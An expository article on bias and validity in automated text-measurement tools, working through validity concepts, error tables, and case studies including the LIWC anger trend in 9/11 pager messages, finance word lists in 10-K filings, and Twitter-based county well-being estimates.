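# Bias in automated text-measurement tools and the validity of research findings built on them

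## What it takes to measure a concept with a text tool

Automated text measurement uses software to turn text into numbers or categories that represent something a researcher wants to study, such as the anger in a set of messages or the hostility of a political debate. Political scientists, psychologists, sociologists and communication scholars use it because archives of news, speeches and social media hold far more text than people can read. The practice is now common. In *Testing Causal Theories with Learned Proxies*, Knox, Lucas and Cho (2022) reviewed three leading political science journals from 2018 to 2020 and found 48 articles that used statistical learning or other computational methods. Over two-thirds of these articles used the methods to estimate a concept that nobody can observe directly, as a step towards testing a theory.

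A researcher might collect a million comments from newspaper websites to find out whether they grew more uncivil over ten years, or whether one party's supporters are ruder than the other's. If the researcher can afford to have people read only a thousand comments, the rest must be measured with a text tool, meaning any procedure that turns text into a score or label. The researcher then reports a share, a trend or a difference between groups, and readers treat the result much as if people had judged all million comments.

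Grimmer and Stewart (2013), in *Text as Data*, a widely used guide for political scientists, accept that automated methods make large collections affordable to analyse, but argue that they do not replace close reading and that researchers must validate them again for each problem. Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023) explain in *ValiTex* that this validation is needed because no theory of language justifies a text tool. Researchers trust a tool because it worked on similar problems before, or because no other method can handle the volume of text, and neither reason is enough to show that it will work on a new body of text.

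### From a concept to an estimate

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how to turn a concept into numbers, using a variant of a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The process starts with a background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word. For incivility, that ranges from bad manners to hate speech. The researcher narrows this to a construct, a definition precise enough to determine which observable features of a text count. A scoring procedure then checks the texts for those features and produces scores. An empirical study adds a further step by combining the scores into a downstream estimate, the quantity it reports.

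Much of the result depends on how researchers narrow the concept to features they can count. In *Online and uncivil?*, Coe, Kenski and Rains (2014) examined more than 6,400 comments on a local newspaper's website and counted features including profanity, aspersions, accusations of lying and disparaging remarks about how someone speaks. Other researchers have counted words in capital letters, exaggerated argument or misinformation. A courteous comment that repeats a false rumour about a vaccine is civil under one of these definitions and uncivil under another, and better software will not settle which is right. The definition also has to specify how to combine the features. A comment with three swear words may count once or three times, and the choice can change the results of a study of trends.

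*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement* (2024) expresses every measurement task in the same form, as the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Specifying each part is useful because changing one can change the quantity being measured. For example, the share of uncivil comments among those that readers submitted differs from the share among those that moderators let stand. If a site tightened its moderation halfway through the decade, the second share would fall even if the first stayed the same.

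Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, warn against treating a construct and the procedure used to score it as the same thing. In one of their examples, American healthcare programmes for high-risk patients sought those with the greatest need for care but ranked them by predicted cost of care. Black and white patients with similar needs had different costs because they had different access to care, and in one model only 18% of the patients picked for extra help were Black. The model could have predicted cost perfectly and still failed, because the mistake was using cost to measure need.

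### Four families of text tool

A word list is a fixed set of words, and a text's score is the percentage of its words that are on the list. A 50-word comment containing two words from a list of insults scores 4%. In some lists, each word has a weight, for instance from −1 for very negative to 1 for very positive, and the score is the average of the weights. The method ignores word order, so "you are an idiot" and "nobody here is an idiot" each count as one insult.

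To train a classifier, people label thousands of texts, and software adjusts numerical weights until its output matches their labels as closely as possible. In logistic regression, one of the simplest versions, each word in a comment adds its weight to a total $z$, and the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the total into a probability that the comment is uncivil. Researchers usually classify a comment as uncivil if this probability is above 0.5. Newer classifiers start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text and adjust it using the labelled examples. In both cases, the weights reflect whatever accompanied the label in those examples, whether or not it belongs to the construct.

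An embedding measure works on words and their company. A word embedding is a list of numbers for each word, learned from which words occur near one another, so that words with similar surroundings get similar numbers. The researcher picks two contrasting sets of words, $A$ and $B$, and scores a target word $w$ by how much closer it lies to one set than to the other:

$$s(w) = \text{average similarity of } w \text{ to } A \; - \; \text{average similarity of } w \text{ to } B$$

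van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, give the example of "manager" lying closer to "man, he, boy" than to "woman, she, girl". Applied to incivility, the method could show whether a party's name sits nearer to "vile" and "stupid" than to "decent" and "honest" in one year's comments. The score describes a word across a whole collection, so it cannot tell which comments are rude. It can also shift with how common the words are and with the choice of sets; van der Wal and colleagues report that sets with similar meanings have sometimes produced contradictory results.

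To use a prompted language model, the researcher writes an instruction in ordinary language, typically containing the definition of incivility and the permitted answers, and attaches a comment. The model generates a reply, and a short script extracts the label from it. A model used this way in place of human coders is called an LLM annotator. Much of its appeal is that it needs no labelled examples to start. However, its answers can change with the wording of the instruction, and a company that hosts a model can alter it between runs. Linköping University (2026) summarises a review by Hurtado Bodell, Keuschnigg and colleagues, who list prompt sensitivity, reproducibility and bias among the reasons to keep such work anchored in a theory of what it measures.

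### Validity and reliability

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. A word list gives the same comment the same score every time, so it is perfectly reliable in this sense, but it may still not measure incivility. Validity is harder to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that it comes in degrees. Researchers argue for it using several kinds of evidence, whose names differ somewhat between disciplines.

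A procedure has content validity if it covers all of the construct and nothing else. Researchers can check this by comparing the tool with the construct's definition. A list of swear words, for example, covers profanity but misses an accusation of lying. People who know the subject from experience are often better at this comparison than the tool's builders. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, a definition of demeaning text omits calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

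To test convergent validity, the researcher scores the same comments with a second tool already validated for incivility and checks whether the scores agree. The check is only as good as the second tool. Jacobs and Wallach point out that different scores for the risk of reoffending would probably agree if they all used arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Two classifiers trained on the same labelled comments will likewise tend to make the same mistakes.

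Discriminant validity means that scores track other constructs only as far as those constructs are related to incivility. A researcher can test this by gathering gloomy but courteous comments, such as condolences after a shooting, and checking whether the tool marks them as uncivil. If it does, it is partly measuring sadness or subject matter, and a year with more shootings will look less civil.

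Researchers test criterion validity by comparing a tool's scores with an outside standard, most often human labels, which are judgements by people who read the texts. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested the Perspective API this way. Perspective is a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that learned from over a million online comments rated for toxicity. They had two people rate each of 219 passages from a month of transcripts of three American news programmes, using ten-point scales such as polite to rude. Perspective's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.51, while the two people rating a passage correlated with each other at between 0.65 and 0.86, so the tool agreed with readers less than readers agreed with each other. For whole transcripts, the correlation between Perspective's scores and the human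 ratings fell to 0.29.

The same data allow a known-groups check, which tests whether a tool puts groups in their known order. Readers found *Hannity* on FOX the most uncivil, then MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show*, then *PBS NewsHour*, with a statistically significant gap between each pair. Perspective also put *Hannity* first, but it rated *NewsHour* as more uncivil than *Maddow*, and this difference was also significant on the passages the readers had rated. Much of the incivility on MSNBC was sarcasm, and one sneering passage about the White House got 7.50 out of 10 from the readers but 0.12 out of 1 from Perspective. This is a weaker test than one with an independent ordering, because the ranking came from readers of the same transcripts and the passages deliberately over-represent rude moments. Even so, a researcher comparing channels could have used Perspective's average scores to support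 a published claim that public television is less civil than a partisan talk show.

### Counting errors

When a tool gives yes-or-no labels, researchers usually summarise its agreement with human labels in a few figures, all calculated from one table of counts. Suppose the counts for the thousand comments are as follows.

| | Tool: uncivil | Tool: civil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers: uncivil | 60 | 40 | 100 |
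| Readers: civil | 54 | 846 | 900 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all comments that the tool labels correctly, (60 + 846) / 1,000, or 90.6%. A tool that labelled every comment civil would reach 90%. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of uncivil comments that the tool catches, 60 of 100. The false positive rate is the share of civil comments that it wrongly labels uncivil, 54 of 900, or 6%. Precision is the share of its "uncivil" labels that are right, 60 of 114, or about 53%. It is low despite the small false positive rate because civil comments are so much more common. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 54 + 40), or about 0.56.

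The downstream estimate behaves differently from all of these. Readers found 10% of comments uncivil and the tool found 11.4%, a fairly small gap given that it missed two-fifths of the uncivil ones, because its false alarms roughly made up the number. A mediocre classifier can estimate a share tolerably. It can also, with exactly the same table, invent a difference between groups. Split the thousand comments evenly between supporters of two parties who are in truth equally uncivil:

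| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments read | 500 | 500 |
| Uncivil according to readers | 50 | 50 |
| Uncivil comments the tool catches | 40 | 20 |
| Civil comments the tool labels uncivil | 37 | 17 |
| Share uncivil according to the tool | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 90.6% |

The tool makes Party A's supporters look twice as rude as Party B's. Neither overall accuracy nor accuracy within each party shows this, because the tool makes 47 mistakes in each party. These are mostly false alarms in Party A and misses in Party B. If the 94 mistakes had been divided between false alarms and misses in the same proportions in both parties, the tool would have put each party's rudeness at 11.4%, and the comparison would have been sound.

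Measurement error can be random or systematic. Jacobs and Wallach explain the difference using a person's height. Each measurement $\hat{h}_n$ equals the true height $h$ plus an error $\epsilon_n$, and if the errors scatter around zero, the average of many measurements converges on the true height. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so the error depends on gender and a larger sample does not remove it. In a study of text, systematic error is error related to another variable in the analysis, such as the author's party, the date or the topic. It is called algorithmic bias when it comes from how the tool was built or trained. Random mislabelling also does harm, mainly by obscuring real differences, but it does not usually create a difference where none exists.

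So the thousand readings are more useful if the researcher computes sensitivity and the false positive rate separately for each group or period the study compares. But dividing the readings this way quickly leaves few comments for each estimate. With 50 uncivil comments per party, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points around Party A's sensitivity of 80% and about 14 around Party B's 40%. Samples of that size are enough to detect this 40-point gap but not a gap of ten points.

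Many tools are released without any such check. In *Three Gaps in Computational Text Analysis Methods for Social Sciences*, Baden, Pipal and colleagues (2022) reviewed the methodological literature and leading publications and identified three gaps. The first is that developers had put technology ahead of validity, with little attention to how a procedure operationalizes a social scientific construct. The second is that the methods extract specific contents or patterns across whole documents, while social scientists often need several complex contents at once, such as the features that make up incivility. The third is the dominance of English-language tools, which holds back comparative research. The first gap bears most directly on the trustworthiness of findings, because researchers can mistake high agreement with a labelled dataset for validation. Wallach and colleagues call this a very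 narrow definition of validity, and the labels themselves are a further weakness.

### What human labels can settle

Every figure in the tables rests on the assumption that the readers labelled the texts correctly. Knox and colleagues note that people who label texts have prejudices and cognitive limits, so their labels can depart from the construct. Sometimes different readers make the same error. Hede and colleagues cite several studies in which annotators, as well as automated systems, more often labelled text as toxic because it was in African American English. If all the readers in a study share that tendency, their labels will be reliable, in the sense that they agree with one another, and a classifier trained on those labels will score well against them, but a comparison of Black and white commenters will be wrong.

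More often coders disagree, and the reason matters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates annotation errors, which come from carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, from variation that reflects real ambiguity or differing values. It cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. The proportions may well differ for incivility, but genuine disagreement seems unlikely to be less common there, because the concept depends on what people find disrespectful.

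Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objected to the usual practice of treating variation in human labels as noise to minimise, because it presupposes a single correct answer for each text. Researchers who share this view, often called perspectivism, keep the individual judgements. One of their reasons is that a majority vote discards the minority's reading; *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that tools built and tested on merged labels may reproduce a majority perspective. Another is that merged labels make it hard to tell a model's mistakes from cases where people themselves differ (*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, 2026). If three readers in five call a comment uncivil and the tool labels it civil, the label counts as an error, although two of the readers would have agreed with it.

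The objection is a good one, but a study that reports a share of uncivil comments has to judge incivility by some standard, and the researcher can state that standard. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) writes reader $i$'s considered view of comment $j$ as $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\mu_j$ is the shared component and $\delta_{ij}$ is the reader's personal departure from it. If the departures cancel out across the people whose judgement the study is about, the average over a representative panel is a reasonable reference. If the panel leans one way, because it consists of students or of one party's supporters, its average leans the same way, and hiring more people of the same kind only makes the biased average more precise.

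Even with the right panel, the result depends on how researchers combine the readers' judgements. Suppose five people read each of a thousand comments. All five call 60 of them uncivil, two of the five call another 100 uncivil, and nobody calls the rest uncivil. By majority vote, 6% of the comments are uncivil, but the average reader finds 10% uncivil. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a tool can match one while missing the other. Keeping the disagreement also costs money, because several people must read each comment. A budget for a thousand readings covers only 200 comments at five readers each, and if a tenth of those are uncivil, only about 20 are available to estimate the tool's sensitivity for both parties together.

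## Word lists used outside their setting, in pager messages and company reports

Reading a sample of texts costs money, so researchers can be tempted to rely on someone else's validation of the tool. In two well-documented cases, one from psychology and one from finance, researchers applied a respected word list to a kind of text it was not designed for.

### How LIWC counts anger

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, is a program that psychologists use to score text for emotions, ways of thinking and personal concerns. Pennebaker, Francis and Booth (2001) explain how it works in *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count*, the manual for the version used on the pager messages. The program converts a text to lower case and looks up each word in a dictionary of 2,300 words and word stems. A match adds one to every category the word belongs to, so "cried" counts towards sadness, negative emotion,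 emotion overall and the past tense. LIWC then divides each category's count by the total number of words.

The anger category had 121 words, among them "hate", "kill" and "pissed". Three judges reviewed the candidates, and a word stayed in if two of them agreed. A few words had rules based on the words next to them. For example, "kind" counts as an emotion word unless the next word is "of". To validate the categories, the developers used essays by 72 psychology students, about half of whom wrote about their deepest feelings on coming to college while the others described an object or event unemotionally. The anger score correlated with judges' ratings at 0.57 across all the essays. Within the two groups it was 0.41, which is a stricter test because it excludes the obvious difference between emotional and unemotional essays. This is moderate evidence that the list measures anger in student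 essays. The manual also tells users to check each file before scoring it, though mostly for misspellings and wrong words.

### Pager messages on 11 September 2001

In November 2009 WikiLeaks published a day's worth of messages to American pagers, small devices that display short texts, from the time of the 2001 terrorist attacks. The psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff scored the messages with LIWC and published the results in 2010. According to Mainz University's press statement *Sadness, fear, anger* (2010), the data contained 573,000 records and 6.4 million words from more than 85,000 pagers. The psychologists split the day into five-minute blocks and calculated the percentage of sadness, anxiety and anger words in each.

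Sadness words barely responded to single events. Anxiety words jumped with each crash and tower collapse, then fell back. Anger words began rising with the first crash and kept climbing until they were almost ten times as frequent as at the start of the day. Pacific Standard's *An Emotional Timeline of Sept. 11, 2001* quotes the authors as writing that anger "never returned to its baseline level". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Anger trumped terror on 9/11*, they also suggested that this anger might help explain acts of discrimination after the attacks, as well as political intolerance and confrontational policy.

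The messages were full of technical codes, which the researchers tried to exclude by counting only words that LIWC recognised. Pury (2011) pointed out in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis* that this filter removed the codes but kept any ordinary English words inside automatic messages. Cynthia Pury, a psychologist at Clemson University who studies courage, had downloaded the data to look for signs of courage, not to check the anger finding, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*. Her spreadsheet displayed the messages line by line, and one kept recurring. It instructed someone to reboot a particular computer and included the word "CRITICAL". LIWC counts "critical" as an anger word, but here it almost certainly meant "urgent".

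Pury searched 280,074 messages for every word in the anger category and found 16,624 instances. Of these, 5,974 (35.9%) were in nearly identical alerts to a single pager. The first alert arrived at 11:42 a.m. By 3:30 p.m. the pager was receiving about 46 every five minutes, and the rate then held steady. Total message traffic fell from the afternoon onwards, so the alerts' share of messages grew, reaching about a sixth in the last block.

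With the alerts removed, the correlation between the time of day and the number of anger words per message dropped from 0.84 to 0.20. The remaining anger words seem to have increased once, around the first attack, rather than steadily through the day. Messages contained an average of 0.019 anger words before the first attack and 0.039 after it, a statistically significant difference, but there was almost no further trend after the attack (a correlation of 0.08, not significant). In the last block, the alerts to the one pager alone supplied about 0.17 anger words per message. Adding the other messages at their average rate gives an estimate of about 0.20, roughly ten times the level before the attack. That is close to the increase reported in 2010, although the original study measured anger as a percentage of words and Pury counted it per message.

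Back, Küfner and Egloff (2011), in *Automatic or the people?*, accepted the correction. In the passages quoted by Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*, they withdrew the claim that anger kept rising through the day. They maintained that anger had increased strongly after the first attack and that the error had not affected their findings on sadness and anxiety.

The second of these claims is reasonable, since "critical" belongs to neither category, though the alerts may have slightly lowered both percentages by adding to the total number of words. The increase after the first attack is less well supported, because the comparison period is two hours of early morning, when people may well send different kinds of messages on any day. The psychologist Abraham Rutchick raised this problem in 2010, telling Pacific Standard that he wanted to see the same analysis for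 10 September. Pury also removed only the alerts sent to one pager, so other automatic messages may remain in the count. The political argument was weakened most, because it relied on anger that accumulated over the day.

### How an unchanged list produced a trend

LIWC counted "critical" as an anger word at every hour, but the mix of messages changed. In the invented figures below, the anger people express stays constant all day at four anger words per hundred messages, and each alert adds one false anger word.

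| Hour starting | Messages from people | Anger words in them | Automatic alerts | Measured anger words per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | 10,000 | 400 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Noon | 10,000 | 400 | 200 | 5.9 |
| 4 p.m. | 8,000 | 320 | 500 | 9.6 |
| 10 p.m. | 4,000 | 160 | 500 | 14.7 |

Measured anger more than triples. Between 4 p.m. and 10 p.m. the number of alerts does not change, but the score still rises by half because people send fewer messages. If alerts had made up 5% of the messages in every hour, the score would have been 8.8 all day. That is more than twice the true level, but because it is constant, a study of the trend would have reached the right conclusion. The error became systematic only because the share of alerts depended on the time, the variable being studied.

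More data would not have helped the pager study, which already covered 6.4 million words. LIWC's *How It Works*, a guide from the program's makers, concedes that the program miscounts some words, such as "mad" in "he's mad for her". It argues that this is seldom a problem, because a happy writer will use other happy words too, and that results become more trustworthy as the number of words grows. That argument holds for scattered mistakes in long texts by people, but not for an alert that contains a single "emotional" word and arrives thousands of times.

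Machine-generated text is common in other sources too. *Emotions in pagers after 9/11*, a teaching handout on the case, cites estimates that between 9% and 15% of Twitter accounts were bots before the company purged many of them in 2018. Whether to remove such text depends on what a study is meant to measure. Bit by Bit's *Dirty*, a section of a textbook on digital social research, gives the example of Wikipedia, where bots make many of the edits. Researchers should exclude these edits when studying how people contribute, but keep them when studying how Wikipedia works as a whole. Spammers who deliberately imitate people are much harder to filter out than one noisy pager, according to the same section.

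### Company reports and the word "liability"

In finance, word lists caused problems even with text that people had written carefully. Researchers have used the share of negative words in financial texts to study how investors respond to tone. Many took their negative words from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, a general-purpose list whose early versions date from the 1960s. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) tested the list on 10-Ks, the annual reports that public companies in the United States file. Their sample had 50,115 filings from 1994 to 2008, containing about 2.5 billion words. They first expanded the list from 2,005 words to 4,187 by adding inflected forms such as plurals.

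They found that 73.8% of the words counted as negative were not typically negative in a financial document. The Harvard list includes "tax", "cost", "capital", "liability" and "foreign". It also includes "board", which in a filing usually means the board of directors, and "vice", which is usually part of "vice-president". Seven words ("tax", "costs", "loss", "capital", "cost", "expense" and "expenses") made up more than a quarter of the negative count, and of these only "loss" is negative in finance. The 73.8% figure depends on the two authors' judgement of how companies typically use each word, but few accountants would dispute the main examples.

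Loughran and McDonald tested whether this affected findings by comparing the share of negative words in a filing with the company's stock return over the four days from the filing date, minus the market's return. If tone carries information, more negative filings should be followed by lower returns. They controlled for company size, share turnover, industry and several other factors. The relationship was not statistically significant with the Harvard list (t = −1.35), but it was with a list they had built for finance (t = −2.64). With the finance list, one more negative word per hundred went with a return about 0.2 percentage points lower. A researcher with only the Harvard list could have concluded that investors ignore the tone of annual reports. The frequency of words like "tax" varies between filings for reasons unrelated to tone, and this noise pulls the estimated relationship towards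 zero.

For the replacement list, they examined every word that occurred in at least 5% of the filings and considered its most likely meaning there. The new list has 2,337 words, about half of which are also on the Harvard list. The additions include "felony", "litigation", "restated" and "misstatement", so the Harvard list had left out words that signal bad news as well as including words that aren't negative in filings.

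They also tried a repair that leaves the list alone and changes how much each word counts. The weight of word $i$ in filing $j$ is

$$w_{i,j} = \frac{1+\log(tf_{i,j})}{1+\log(a_j)} \times \log\frac{N}{df_i}$$

where $tf_{i,j}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the filing, $a_j$ is the filing's average word count, $N$ is the number of filings and $df_i$ is the number of filings that contain the word. The first part adjusts for the length of the filing and stops a word that occurs a hundred times from counting a hundred times as much as a word that occurs once. The second part is close to zero for a word found in nearly every filing, such as "tax". With these weights the two lists performed almost identically (t = −3.16 for Harvard and −3.11 for the finance list).

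The weights do not correct for misread words that are common in one industry and rare elsewhere. The formula gives these words extra weight because few filings contain them. "Mine" was the most frequent Harvard negative word in the filings of coal and precious-metal companies, and it made up over a quarter of the negative count in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines. "Cancer" ranked tenth for drug companies, and "crude" seventh for oil companies. If drug stocks fell for an unrelated reason, a study without controls for industry could attribute the fall to the negative tone of drug companies' reports. Loughran and McDonald recommended their own list mainly to avoid this error. They demonstrated the risk of such a false finding but, unlike Pury, did not overturn a particular published one.

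The finance list also has limits. Even with all the controls, the regressions explained only about 2.5% of the variation in returns. In news stories about companies, the list's correlation with same-day returns was −0.044, barely stronger than the Harvard list's −0.039. What negative words predict can also depend on who writes them. Earlier research had found that negative news stories precede disappointing earnings, but in the annual reports, more negative words preceded earnings that beat analysts' forecasts, whichever list was used. Loughran and McDonald suggest that managers may be trying to lower expectations.

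*The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis (Digest Summary)* (Larocco, 2015) describes a later analysis of more than 77,000 10-Ks, which found that Diction, another general-purpose program, was also unsuitable for measuring their tone.

### What reading the texts would have caught

The two failures need different repairs. Deleting the alerts fixes the pager data. Removing "critical" from the list would also have corrected the trend, but it would have missed people who used the word in anger. Deletion does not work for the company reports, because every filing discusses tax and costs, so the researcher has to change the list or the weights. Some sources need both repairs. Loughran and McDonald left out the exhibits attached to each filing partly because, after a change in the law, most filings included a standard certificate with the words "untrue", "omit", "weaknesses" and "fraud". Their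 main conclusions held with the exhibits included, but a researcher studying whether company reports grew gloomier over those years could have mistaken the certificate for a change in mood.

Reading a few hundred of the right passages would have exposed the main error in both cases. Of 300 anger words drawn at random from the pager messages and read in context, about 108 would have come from the same reboot alert. Even a sample of 20 anger words would almost certainly have included one from the alert. A random sample of 300 from all the messages would have contained only about six alerts, which a tired reader might miss. A sample from before 11:42 a.m. would have contained none, while in the last block of time more than four-fifths of the anger words came from alerts. Reading a separate sample for each part of the day would have revealed both the error and its growth.

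A typical 10-K runs to 20,000 words, so for company reports it makes sense to check each flagged word with only the sentence around it. Of 300 such passages, about 220 (73%, plus or minus five percentage points) would have been neutral. The person checking needs some knowledge of accounting to judge words like "liability", though anyone can see that "vice-president" is neutral. A sample across all industries would probably have included too few mining companies for "mine" to stand out. With a table of the most frequent flagged words in each industry, a researcher could spot it in minutes. The same table for each hour of the pager data would have shown "critical" near the top.

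Neither check finds the words a list leaves out. Loughran and McDonald went through all the common words in the filings, not only those on the Harvard list, and so found that the list lacked "felony" and "misstatement."

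## Emotion words across regions and groups

Anyone reading the flagged passages in the pager messages and the company reports could see the mistake. A word list can also fail when most of its words mean what its makers assumed, because people in different places or groups use those words at different rates. Reading the passages will not reveal this error, which researchers found by comparing text scores with survey answers, first across American counties and then between Black and white Facebook users.

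### Well-being in 1,208 counties

Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, tested whether tweets can stand in for surveys of how happy and satisfied people are. They used 1.29 billion tweets, posted from 2009 to 2015 by 5.7 million users they could match to one of 1,208 US counties, and 1.73 million responses to a Gallup telephone survey from the same counties and years. Gallup measured life satisfaction by asking people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, and also asked whether they had felt happiness, worry or sadness for much of the previous day. County averages on the ladder differ little (mean 6.97, standard deviation 0.17), so the text tools had to detect small differences.

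Two of the tools, LIWC's list of positive emotion words and LabMT, were popular word lists. LabMT contains about 10,000 common words that people rated from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). The researchers also tried trained models. WWBP Affect and Swiss Chocolate were trained on posts labelled for emotion, a "Facebook model" on the posts of 2,143 people who had answered the ladder question themselves, and a "county model" directly on the Gallup averages.

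Counties with higher scores on the word lists tended to report lower life satisfaction. The correlation was −0.21 for LIWC and −0.27 for LabMT, and LIWC's positive emotion score rose with the share of people reporting sadness (0.25). The trained models correlated positively with life satisfaction, as expected, from 0.24 for Swiss Chocolate's positive score to 0.39 for the Facebook model and 0.62 for the county model. Other researchers had already used LabMT to estimate the happiness of American states and cities. A county map made the same way would tend to show less satisfied counties as happier.

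### How three words reversed the sign

A few words make up most of any text, and a few words on a list make up most of the matches. "Lol", "love" and "good" accounted for about a quarter of the positive emotion words LIWC counted, so a county's score depended heavily on how often its users wrote those three words.

People in poorer counties wrote "lol" and "love" more often. "Lol" can mark flirting, irony or sympathy as well as amusement, and "love" is common in casual talk between friends. These misleading positive words were most frequent in the South and Southeast, but region alone does not explain LIWC's negative correlation with life satisfaction, which remained (−0.26) when the researchers compared counties only with others in the same state and region. Some negative words were more frequent in happier counties, including "critical" (the word in the pager alerts), "frustrating" and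 "embarrassing", probably because older and better educated people use them more. The LabMT list counts "taxes" and "mortgage" as negative, but people write about them more in affluent places.

Affluence in turn goes with well-being. An index of county income and education correlated with life satisfaction at 0.59 and with LIWC's positive emotion score at −0.40. If affluence were the only connection between the score and life satisfaction, the correlation between them would be the product of these two:

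$$-0.40 \times 0.59 \approx -0.24$$

The actual figure was −0.21, so the link with affluence is enough to produce the whole reversal.

Deleting the three words changed LIWC's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. This is good evidence that those words caused the wrong sign, but it does not validate the shortened list. The researchers picked frequent words that they already knew correlated negatively with the survey, so some improvement was guaranteed. The correlation with life satisfaction rose only to −0.06.

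People who write "love" more often can be happier than others in their county even if the counties where the word is more common are less happy. Suppose that in a richer county 80% of people are content, and that positive words make up 3% of what content people write and 2% of what discontented people write. In a poorer county 60% are content, and positive words make up 5% and 4% of what the two groups write. Within each county, content people use more positive words. But the average is 2.8% in the richer county and 4.6% in the poorer one, so a comparison of the averages would wrongly rank the poorer county as happier.

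LIWC's positive emotion list also barely worked within a population. Jaidka and colleagues gave the Gallup questions to 2,321 Facebook users who shared their posts, and the list's scores correlated with life satisfaction at only 0.04. The odd pattern of individual words did not appear in this sample, which supports the view that the reversal comes from differences between places. LIWC's negative emotion list did much better. According to the paper's supplement, its scores correlated with life satisfaction at −0.26, which was as strong as the best trained model's correlation (0.26). Rejecting all word lists would therefore be too harsh, although even a correlation of 0.26 is far too weak to assess one person's well-being.

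### What the trained models measure

Jaidka and colleagues concluded that trained models "seem to generate valid geographical estimates of well-being". The word lists had failed because their scores fell as affluence rose. The trained models' scores rose with affluence, which could give their correlation with life satisfaction the right sign whether or not they measured well-being. The table repeats the multiplication for several tools, using correlations from Jaidka and colleagues' supplement. The last column gives each tool's correlation with life satisfaction after controlling for the index of income and education.

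| Tool | Correlation with affluence | Multiplied by 0.59 | Actual correlation with life satisfaction | With affluence controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC positive emotion | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.21 | 0.02 |
| LabMT | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| PERMA positive emotion | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Swiss Chocolate positive | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| WWBP Affect | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
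| Facebook model | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Affluence accounts for nearly all of Swiss Chocolate's correct result and also for LIWC's wrong one. PERMA, a word list limited to less ambiguous words, also had the right sign, so training does not explain why some tools "worked" and others did not. Single words show the same pattern. "Great" correlated with life satisfaction at 0.23, as expected of a positive word, but at −0.02 once the researchers controlled for income and education.

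Controlling for affluence may be too strict. Money probably makes people more satisfied with their lives, so the control also removes some real differences in well-being. The near-zero figures therefore do not prove that the tools measure only affluence. However, for most of these tools, the county correlations cannot distinguish a measure of life satisfaction from a measure of affluence, which makes them weak evidence of validity. The results for happiness are a little better. With affluence controlled, WWBP Affect and Swiss Chocolate's positive score still correlated with happiness at 0.11 and 0.12, but LIWC's list without its three words reached 0.16.

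The county model is a separate case because it was trained on the same survey that the researchers judged it against. They avoided the most obvious circularity by training it on 90% of the counties, testing it on the other 10% and rotating until they had tested every county. Its 0.62 therefore describes counties whose survey answers it was not trained on. But a model trained this way uses any wording that predicts the survey, whether or not it expresses a feeling, and Twitter language predicted the affluence index at 0.85. The index alone predicted life satisfaction at 0.59. For happiness the language added more, with 0.51 compared with 0.35 for the index. The language therefore carried information beyond income and education, though this could reflect other differences between counties, such as religion or age.

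Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues (2023) defend the trained models in *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures*, a chapter that shares several authors with the county study. They argue that accurate predictions for places the model was not trained on show that researchers can handle the biases of social media, including people's habit of presenting themselves favourably. This is a fair argument for using a model to fill in counties where Gallup interviewed too few people. It is much less convincing as an argument that the model measures well-being, because a model that had learned to detect homeowners would pass the same test. That model's estimates of satisfaction could rise if mortgage rates jumped and worried owners tweeted about their mortgages.

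Jaidka and colleagues also trained a model on tweets from 2012–2013 and found that its predictions correlated at 0.47 with life satisfaction in 2015–2016 across 373 counties. But affluent counties mostly stay affluent, so this does not test whether changes in language follow changes in well-being. Kjell and colleagues cite better evidence from Austria, where estimates from a word list combined with a language model correlated at 0.93 with the daily mood of a newspaper's readers over 20 days. A repeat with tweets found a correlation of 0.63. Affluence cannot explain these results, because a country's income hardly changes in 20 days. However, 20 days is a short series, and the second estimate is compatible with values from 0.26 to 0.84.

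Whether a published finding holds depends on what it claims. In a study of whether richer counties are happier, Swiss Chocolate would give about the right answer, because its positive score correlates with affluence at 0.40, and happiness in the survey correlates with affluence at 0.35. LIWC would give the opposite answer. Neither tool would be much use for studying what makes counties satisfied apart from money, because the part of each score unrelated to affluence barely tracks life satisfaction.

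### Depression in the posts of Black and white users

Comparing people instead of counties removes the problem of averages, but groups can still express the same feeling differently. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) examined this in 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half white. The two groups had similar ages and proportions of men and women. Participants shared their posts and completed the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question questionnaire on depression symptoms.

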